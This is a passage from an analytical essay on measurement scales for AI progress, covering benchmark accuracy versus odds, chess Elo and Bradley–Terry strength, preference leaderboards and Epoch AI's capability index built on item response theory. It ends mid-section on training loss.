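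FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The hardest problems take specialists days. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch released the set in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then reached 31% (longform.social, *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem*, 2026), and its successor reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The last two scores in the table, for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The odds are the number of problems solved divided by the number unsolved.

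| Date | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 81% | 0.23 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 69% | 0.45 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 62% | 0.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 7.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2.4% | 40 |

Measured by accuracy, progress slowed. Models gained 50 points from March to June and 10 from June to September, so the plot is an S-curve that flattens at the end. Progress was steady when measured by the error rate, which fell by a factor of five in each quarter and so forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 7 in the first quarter and about 33 in the second, so by that measure progress sped up.

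The March and June scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Part of the spring's increase must therefore come from the revision. The disagreement between the columns doesn't depend on it, because even if the revision alone had raised the March model's score to 50%, the gains in accuracy would still have shrunk, from 38 points to 10, and the gains in odds would still have grown, from 6 to 33.

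The small number of test questions is a bigger problem for the odds. The revised set has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means the model solved 40. Solving one fewer would have cut the odds from 40 to 19.5, and solving one more would have made them infinite. Models do vary by a problem or two from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved different sets of six problems.

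When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers usually turn to a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) assembles 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on them. The same model scores near the top of another mathematics benchmark, and neither percentage measures how far it is from the best possible mathematician.

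### Falling error rates and the value of AI

Felten, whose doubts about explosive growth partly concern measurement, built a small model of what a falling error rate is worth. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, a right answer has value R and a wrong one has the lower value W. People make errors at a constant rate, the AI system's error rate e falls exponentially, and users switch to AI once it makes fewer errors than people do. From then on the value of each decision is

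V = R − (R − W)e

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar and a wrong answer is worth nothing. People err 5% of the time, and the AI's error rate is 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% in successive years. For the first three years, users rely on people and get an average of 95 cents per decision. The AI matches people in the fourth year, and the value then rises to 97.5 cents and 98.75 cents, approaching a dollar. Half of the improvement AI can bring comes in the year after it matches people. Plotted over decades, the value looks like a single step, even though the error rate halves every year.

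Felten admits that better answers to one task could help with others, or lead people to use more such answers. A commenter on the post asked whether a sudden step from barely useful to nearly perfect would itself be a kind of singularity if it happened across most human tasks. The model can't be used to answer this because it fixes both the task and the value of a perfect answer in advance. The levelling-off follows from that choice, so it is evidence about a single bounded task but little evidence about intelligence in general.

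The step can also come at a different time. If a job requires 100 correct decisions in a row, an error rate of 5% per decision gives a 0.6% chance of finishing it. At 1% the chance is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. An AI system whose error rate on single decisions fell below the human rate long ago could still look useless at the whole job, and then seem to learn it suddenly.

### Scoring rules that create or remove jumps

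Researchers disagreed about this kind of suddenness. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did well, with a sharp rise in between. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

In response, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-digit answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰.

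| Each digit correct | Whole ten-digit answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

As the left column rises in equal steps, the right column barely changes for a long stretch and then rises steeply. Raising p to the tenth power keeps the models in the same order, so each column is a monotone rescaling of the other.

The three researchers tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The jumps appeared when they required an exact match, but improvement was gradual when they counted how many symbols of an answer were wrong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of them exact match. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks, which nobody had considered emergent, by counting a network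 as successful only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

Wei replied in a blog post that for many tasks people care about the strict rule, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. On this view the jump is a real change in usefulness, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised a more direct difficulty in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On several benchmarks, their models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The curve still bent when the researchers graded models on the probability they gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit. Some other rescaling could straighten the curve, but anyone proposing it would have to explain why it measures the ability better than the probability of being right.

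## Chess ratings and winning odds

Chess players test each other, so nobody has to choose a set of questions. Their ratings also predict the share of points one player will take from another, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, and anyone can check these predictions. If any measure of machine ability is on a ratio scale, a measure based on these ratings is a good candidate.

### From odds to ratings

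Elo ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a positive number π called a strength. In the form given in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), player i beats player j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A player with strength 3 has 3 to 1 odds of beating a player with strength 1, and so wins 75% of the time. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent, and a player with strength zero always loses. Strength therefore has a true zero and meaningful ratios.

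Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, derives the formula from a contest in the University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). In each round, each player does either well or badly, and the contest continues until one does well and the other does badly. Suppose the first player does well 75% of the time and the second 60%. The first player wins a round with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 and loses it with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the first player's odds of winning the contest are 2 to 1. This equals the first player's odds of doing well (3 to 1) divided by the second's (1.5 to 1).

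An Elo rating R is the logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted:

R = 400 log₁₀ π + constant

The expected score of player 1 against player 2 is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

| Rating gap | Ratio of strengths | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

Only the gap between two ratings affects the prediction, so the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. When Arpad Elo devised the ratings, the US Chess Federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide. Regan suspects that Elo wanted a gap of one class to correspond to a 75% score, which needs odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, which Elo rounded to 0.5, so a gap of two classes, or 400 points, multiplies the odds by ten.

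### The 2018 dispute over computer chess

Felten used these ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In a post on the CITP blog, he plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found that they rose in a nearly straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might show the same diminishing returns.

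Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten replied in his next post for Princeton CITP, where he called exponentiated Elo "ExpElo". This rating is the same as the Bradley–Terry strength. He granted that it makes exactly the same predictions as Elo and is just as good mathematically.

Felten estimated that computer ratings had risen by about 50 points a year. Since 10^(50/400) is about 1.33, the programs' odds against a fixed opponent grew by about 33% a year and doubled every 2.4 years. Thirty years at that pace adds 1,500 points, which multiplies the odds by about 5,600. Felten also estimated that computing power doubled every 18 months, so each doubling came with about 75 rating points, or 54% better odds.

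Felten preferred Elo as the more natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI and the federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. But equal steps in Elo are equal multiples of strength, so the classes are just as regular on the strength scale. The federation also chose the width of its classes before Elo fitted his formula to them. Felten's evidence is about what chess officials found convenient and has little to do with how much better one player is than another.

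Regan's data offer a better argument for Elo. He compared human players' moves with those a strong program would choose, which measures skill without reference to the opponent's. In games from 2010 to 2019, the average value that players lost through inferior moves, adjusted for the state of the game, fell in almost a straight line as ratings rose, while the share of moves that matched the program's first choice followed a curve. In games from late 2024, after officials had corrected the ratings, the share of matching moves followed a straight line and the value lost curved below 1800. Using move quality to choose between scales therefore requires first deciding how to measure it.

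In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord disagrees with Felten, calling strength the more fundamental measure and Elo just its logarithm. Yet he concludes only that it is unclear which description is best, not that chess progress is exponential. That seems right. The 33% is a real growth rate, but of odds. If someone defined chess ability as the square root of strength and adjusted the prediction formula to match, ability would have grown by about 15% a year and every prediction would be the same.

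Game results show how often one player beats another as well as who is stronger. Liedes's comment that only the order of the players is real therefore goes too far in the other direction, and Felten conceded too much when he called it arguably correct for chess. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 100 points above an opponent will score 64%, whether they are beginners or masters, and game results can contradict that prediction. Jeffrey Sonas, a statistician for FIDE, the international chess federation, found that ratings below 2000 had become poor predictors. According to the University at Buffalo notes, FIDE responded in March 2024 by compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player at 1500 moved to 1700, and one at 1900 moved to 1940. This kept the players in that range in the same order and changed only the gaps between them, so it would have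 been unnecessary if only the order mattered.

### Perfect play

Felten thought the choice between the two scales would soon stop mattering, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose Alice makes one inferior move in every two games. Felten infers that half her games contain no mistake, and that she draws those even against a perfect opponent. She then scores at least 25%, which puts her no more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten cited research by Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. The best program on Felten's graph was rated about 3400, and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's new self-taught program, was perhaps at 3500. At 50 points a year, progress would level off within a couple of years.

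That ceiling is hard to locate. In *truth from zero* (2017), Regan acknowledged that many people considered the estimate low. One of Felten's commenters, an International Master in correspondence chess, thought AlphaZero's results refuted the idea that programs were close to perfection. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* gives a rough figure of 4000, from the chess journalist Frederic Friedel. Such estimates can easily differ. If a 2800 player drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the 1% score would put the opponent's rating at about 3600. With one draw in five hundred, it would be about 4000. Nobody can observe which is right, since no perfect opponent exists. The correspondence player suggested a partial test, which is to count how often a program goes wrong in positions with seven or fewer pieces, all of which computers have solved.

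Ratings have since passed 3600. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), which tests chess programs against each other, rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. This does not refute Regan's estimate, because a rating list for programs has its own arbitrary zero. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports two lists for chess variants that shuffle the starting positions, with Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one and 3829 on the other. The gaps between programs differ less across lists than the ratings themselves, but they can still differ. Stockfish 18 leads Dragon 3.3 by 95 points on both lists, but it leads Halogen 16 by 198 points on one and 121 on the other.

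Improvements between versions are better evidence about Felten's forecast, and they show that progress did not stop within a couple of years of 2018. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more.

### Draws

A perfect player also makes the treatment of draws important. Suppose one program wins three games for every one it loses. If there are no draws, it scores 75% and the rating gap is 191 points. If 80% of the games are draws, it wins 15% and loses 5%, so it scores 55% and the gap is only 35 points. On the CCRL list, programs rated around 2500 draw roughly 20% to 30% of their games, and those at the top draw 75% to 90%. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports a 3,000-game match in which Stockfish beat a rival program, Leela, 422 times, lost 382 times and drew 2,196 times. Stockfish's lead is about 5 points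 if draws are counted and about 17 if they are left out.

The "winning odds" in chess are ratios of expected points, and progress measured this way shrinks as draws become more common. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, guessed that leaving draws out would make the top programs' improvements look bigger. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the program Komodo, replied that such a rating was already called WILO, for wins and losses. His rule of thumb for estimating it was to start games from openings on the edge between a win and a draw, then double the measured Elo gain.

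Whether the rating has a ceiling depends on how it treats draws. If chess is a draw with best play, a perfect player never loses. When draws count as half a point, an opponent who sometimes draws with the perfect player is a finite number of rating points behind. When draws are left out, the perfect player's odds against anyone who ever loses to it are infinite. Like Ord's mean time between failures, a WILO rating can go to infinity when performance merely becomes perfect.

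Perfect players can also have different ratings. In a drawn position, a perfect player may choose any move that keeps the draw, and some of those moves are harder for the opponent to answer correctly. Two machines that never make a theoretical mistake could therefore score quite differently against people.

### Luck and cycles

The odds also depend on how much luck the game involves. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all chess games, and the players play the rest as usual. Someone who used to score 91% against a weaker player now scores about 70%, and the rating gap falls from 400 points to about 150, though neither player has changed. Longer contests have the opposite effect. If there are no draws, a player who wins 64% of single games wins about 70% of best-of-three matches, so a gap of 100 points becomes about 150.

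This makes it risky to compare gaps between different games. According to Regan's notes, eleven classes of 200 points separate an adult beginner at chess from the world champion. Under the same formula, only about two classes separate the worst professional American football team from the best. The football range is narrower partly because every team in the league is already very good and partly because a weaker team can get lucky. The ratings alone don't show how much each of these contributes.

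Some results don't fit any rating. Suppose program A beats program B at odds of 2 to 1, B beats C at 2 to 1, and C beats A at 2 to 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at 4 to 1. The model's best fit to this cycle gives all three programs the same strength and predicts even games, which is wrong for all three pairs. Changing the scale doesn't help, because the results don't rank the programs in any consistent order.

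Cycles can make measured strength grow when there has been no real improvement. If a company releases C, then B, then A, then C again and so on, each release beats the one before it at 2 to 1. Someone who tests each program only against its predecessor will record a gain of 120 points every time. After nine such gains, measured strength has risen 512-fold, but the program is identical to the first. Testing against many opponents helps prevent this error. The CCRL list, for example, uses nearly two million games between 2,782 programs. This is harder to do for a machine far ahead of all others, because it has no varied opponents at its own level.

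### Tasks without an opponent

Most of what people want from AI is not a contest, but a rating system can treat a task as an opponent. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* does this for rock climbing. A climber wins by getting up a route within the time limit and otherwise loses to it. The route's strength is its difficulty, and a 400-point gain in the climber's rating again multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

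Benchmarks can be treated the same way. If one AI model solves half of a set of equally hard problems and another solves a third, their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 1 to 2, so the first has twice the strength of the second. This ratio is a property of the models only if it also holds on easier and harder problems. Even then, it compares only their odds on problems of that kind. Being good at chess mostly means beating opponents, but answering questions is only part of what mathematicians do, so doubling the odds of a right answer doesn't necessarily double anything else.

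Leaderboards based on human preferences rate AI models against each other, as chess ratings do with players, but votes decide the winner. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a change it calls "purely cosmetic". A model rated 1,500 is therefore not 50% better than one rated 1,000. The underlying ratio scale measures the odds that a voter will prefer one model's answer to another's, for the mix of questions and voters on the site.

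Those odds can change for reasons other than ability. A developer who learns that voters like friendly answers could win more votes without making the answers more accurate. Voters may also be unable to tell which answer is better. Suppose they can tell on only a fifth of questions and choose at random on the rest. A model that gives the better answer every time would then get just 60% of the votes, or odds of 1.5 to 1. As models improve beyond voters' ability to judge them, the gaps between models on such a leaderboard would shrink, and progress would appear to slow even if the models were improving as fast as ever.

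## Indices that put many AI benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can distinguish AI models only for a short time, because the best models soon score near 100%. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to link many benchmarks, as test companies link the tests for different school years. The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that Borsboom and Mellenbergh defended against Michell.

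### From the Rasch model to slopes

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question as the opponent. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

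In the Rasch model, the odds that an AI model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b are e^θ divided by e^b. If model A has ability 2 and model B has ability 1, then on a question of difficulty 0, A succeeds 88% of the time and B 73%, which are odds of 7.4 and 2.7. On a question of difficulty 3, they succeed 27% and 12% of the time, which are odds of 0.37 and 0.14. A's odds are 2.7 times B's on both questions because the difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Ability is therefore on an interval scale, and e^θ is on a ratio scale of odds, like the Bradley–Terry strength of a chess player.

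Few real tests fit this model, because questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each question, which psychologists call its discrimination:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

One unit of ability now multiplies the odds by e^a, which is 1.6 on a question with slope 0.5 and 7.4 on a question with slope 2. The ratio of A's odds to B's therefore depends on the question, and e^θ no longer has its simple meaning. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the slope is in effect the unit of the Rasch scale, so letting it vary means accepting that the questions measure ability in different units.

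Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, explain how to apply these models to AI, with systems as test-takers and tasks as questions. They also describe a three-parameter version, which adds a floor for lucky guesses. They say a well-chosen set of tasks should contain none with a negative slope, meaning none on which stronger systems do worse.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

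Epoch AI treats each benchmark as if it were one question, and uses a model's average score in place of the chance of a right answer:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method and fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

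Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

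Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Epoch estimates all of them together from the scores. This links models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have slope 1. Model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore three units more difficult. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above A's. Model C was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is two units below A's and four below B's.

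No set of values fits hundreds of scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that fit best. Ho and colleagues minimized the squared errors. The current index uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

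Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. The formula also has no finite capability value for a model that scores 100% on every benchmark.

The zero and the unit of the scale are set by convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because C and D enter the formula only as the difference C − D. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

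Because of these conventions, the index has no true zero. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale, but 46% above it on the 2025 paper's scale, where the two models scored 2.65 and 1.81. The relative sizes of the gaps between models change much less. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 in the paper and 136.5 in an early version of Epoch AI's index, about a third of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in both cases.

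Taking exponentials turns Elo ratings into a ratio scale of winning odds, but it does not work for this index because the same gap in points multiplies the expected odds by different amounts on different benchmarks. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for example, multiply the expected odds by about 5 on WeirdML and by about 67 on ARC-AGI.

### Where the equal intervals come from

The ECI's equal intervals come from the logistic curve. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark correspond to equally spaced ECI values under that curve, but other curves would space them differently.

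| Curve | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 73% to 88% | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 1.0 | equal |
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.56 | 8% smaller |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.62 | 0.81 | 32% larger |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% smaller |

If three models released a year apart got these scores, progress would be steady on the logistic curve, slowing on the normal curve and the straight line, and speeding up on the log-error scale.

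Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess officials replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because, as Lewis notes, weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two fit about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. Scores near 0% and 100% would best distinguish the curves, but in AI benchmarks those scores are also noisy.

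The researchers started by assuming that a benchmark's score rises roughly in a straight line with capability until it nears the floor or the ceiling, and they used the logistic curve to make the line level off smoothly there. In the middle of a benchmark's range, equal steps in capability therefore correspond to roughly equal gains in percentage points. This is a reasonable convention, but it is hard to see why it should be a fact about intelligence.

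Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, because each model is tested on several benchmarks and most sensible curves are similar in the middle. To show this, Lewis replaced the ECI values with the models' ranks and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two, and the graphs do look alike. But a correlation that high doesn't settle whether growth is accelerating. The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 have a correlation of 0.98 with their ranks, even though the last step is three times the first.

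### One curve shape for every benchmark

The index also depends on the stronger assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. This lets Epoch use the same unit of capability for new benchmarks as for old ones.

Suppose models X and Y take an old benchmark and a new one. Y leads X by 1 logit on the old benchmark and by 2 on the new one, so the new benchmark is twice as steep. A later model, Z, is too good for the old benchmark to measure, but it leads Y by 2 logits on the new one. Dividing that lead by 2 to adjust for the steeper slope puts Z one unit above Y, as far as Y is above X, so progress has been steady.

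If the new benchmark's curve gets steeper towards the top, perhaps because its harder questions are all about equally hard, Z's lead over Y would represent a smaller gain in capability, and progress would have slowed. The scores are the same in both cases. Giving Z the old benchmark wouldn't show which case is true, because Z would score close to 100% on it.

Lewis argues that the main weakness of the index is that the tests change along with the models they measure, because designers make benchmarks that can separate the models of the day. The fit can distinguish faster progress from steeper benchmarks only because it assumes that all the curves are logistic, and the real curves match that shape to varying degrees. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is one disputed explanation for an apparent acceleration that year.

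Mokken scaling is a form of IRT that lets each benchmark's curve take any shape, provided that scores never fall as capability rises. One can then replace every capability C with e^C, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. This holds for any increasing rescaling, so Mokken scaling yields only an ordinal scale, which ranks models but doesn't measure the gaps between them.

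Counting places in the ranking doesn't recover the size of the gaps between models. In an example from Lewis, a company far ahead of its rivals has a powerful model in reserve. Releasing that model alone raises the top rank by one, while releasing 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model raises it by 100.

At the other extreme, an index could use only benchmarks with equal slopes, so that the Rasch model holds. That would give an interval scale with a clear meaning, since each step would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every benchmark. But, as Lewis objects, it would measure only success at answering benchmark questions. The ECI falls somewhere between this approach, which makes strong assumptions about a narrow quantity, and one whose weak assumptions leave only an order.

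### What Epoch AI says the index is linear in

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It says that the slope of a trend means nothing in itself, but that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. An interval scale permits these claims, and Epoch makes no claim about percentages.

Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. For example, the evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the index went with exponential growth in the time horizon.

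One way to check the index's intervals is to ask people how impressive they found each advance. In a version of the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second gap is about 60% larger than the first, yet many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later progress less noticeable, and that sparse early data made the first gap unreliable. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, that intervals derived from a modelling assumption were unlikely to match people's impressions. The sparse data make this a weak test of the index, but if impressions don't support treating its steps as equal, some other justification is needed.

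### How well the method holds up

Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by 0.55 units a year among models that set a new record when they came out. To check this estimate, they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixed the zero and the unit of the scale made little difference.

They also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't. The difference was not statistically significant.

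These are good reasons to trust the rough order of the models and the general direction of the trend. They are weaker evidence for the intervals between models, because nearly all the checks still use the logistic curve.

The researchers also tested whether the method would detect a sudden acceleration. In their simulation, capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers added noise, fitted the index to the simulated scores, and looked for a bend in the trend of the best models. With moderate noise, they detected the change within two or three months.

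The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The researchers recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. Like Briggs's simulation of schoolchildren, these simulations build in a true capability with known intervals, so they can't show that real capability has such intervals.

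Ho and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them.
- Most of the benchmarks test areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and they cover only part of the work that people would pay for.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight in the fit, although no model would have answered a single new question.

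### Several abilities instead of one

The researchers also concede that no single number fully captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

A single scale captures much of the variation in models' benchmark results. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks with enough models in common, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures for model ability using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A general ability combined with a separate ability for each benchmark predicted unseen answers best,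 with an average error of 0.21. A general ability alone did almost as well, with an error of 0.23.

IRT assumes that once we know a model's ability, its success on one question provides no further information about its success on another. Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions remained linked under every structure they tried, including those with extra abilities. Linked questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so a fit that ignores the links will look more precise than it is.

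Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch scales these indices to the same level, they can show a model's relative strengths but not whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at programming.

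A single scale is much harder to defend when it includes people as well as models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A scale that gives each test-taker one ability and each test one difficulty cannot reproduce both patterns. Lewis suggests that a common axis works within each group because human brains are similar to each other and language models are similar to each other, but that the two groups' axes match poorly.

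Several axes can accommodate both patterns, but fitting them takes more data than researchers have. Researchers have tested most models on only a few of the benchmarks, and very different sets of axes can fit such sparse results equally well. They have also mostly given ordinary people the tests that people find easy and experts the hard ones, so placing both groups on the same axes requires an assumption, such as that experts would do at least as well as everyone else on the easy tests. Even with perfect data, each axis would have its own growth rate, and a single rate for "intelligence" would depend on how the axes were weighted.

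### Better data and general scales

It would help with some of these problems if developers published the result for every question along with the average, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Researchers can use such data to find faulty questions, test whether a benchmark measures one ability or several, and check the shape of the curves in more detail. But the equal intervals would still depend on an assumed curve, as Michell and his critics agree.

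Another problem is that IRT defines abilities and difficulties relative to a particular set of systems and tasks. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that changing either can change all the estimates. They also propose a measure of generality, which is high when a system solves nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it. By this measure, a pocket calculator that fails only on numbers too long for its display is general at multiplication, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be.

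Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues have since tried to build scales that don't depend on who takes the test. Their method, ADeLe, rates in advance how demanding each task is on 18 dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, these ratings can be used to check which abilities a benchmark actually tests and to profile each model's abilities. A new model's results don't change the ratings, so the scale stays fixed as AI improves.

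The team claims that these demand levels behave much like a ratio scale, with zero for a task that makes no demand of a given kind. A meaningful zero is an advantage over the ECI, but it isn't enough for a growth rate. A task at level 4 demands twice as much as one at level 2 only if the steps between levels are also equal, and written descriptions of the levels can't guarantee that. Relabelling levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 3 and 9 would keep the zero and the order but change the ratios. One could define steps as equal when each cuts a model's odds of success by the same factor, but that would again assume the logistic curve.

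## Training loss and effective compute

Training loss and effective compute already have units, whereas contests and question sets give a scale with equal steps only if a curve is assumed. Loss is measured in nats or bits, the units of information theory, and compute is a count of arithmetic operations.

### Nats, bits and perplexity

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The training loss L is the average of this loss over many tokens. L is in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

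A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. A model that alternates between 1/2 and 1/32 has the same average loss, because its loss alternates between 1 bit and 5 bits. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss in nats, so both models have a perplexity of 8. On average, they are as uncertain as if they were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

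Loss has a true zero, which would mean predicting every token with certainty. No model can get there, because text contains real surprises. Researchers therefore describe the fall in loss with a formula that has a floor, which they call a scaling law:

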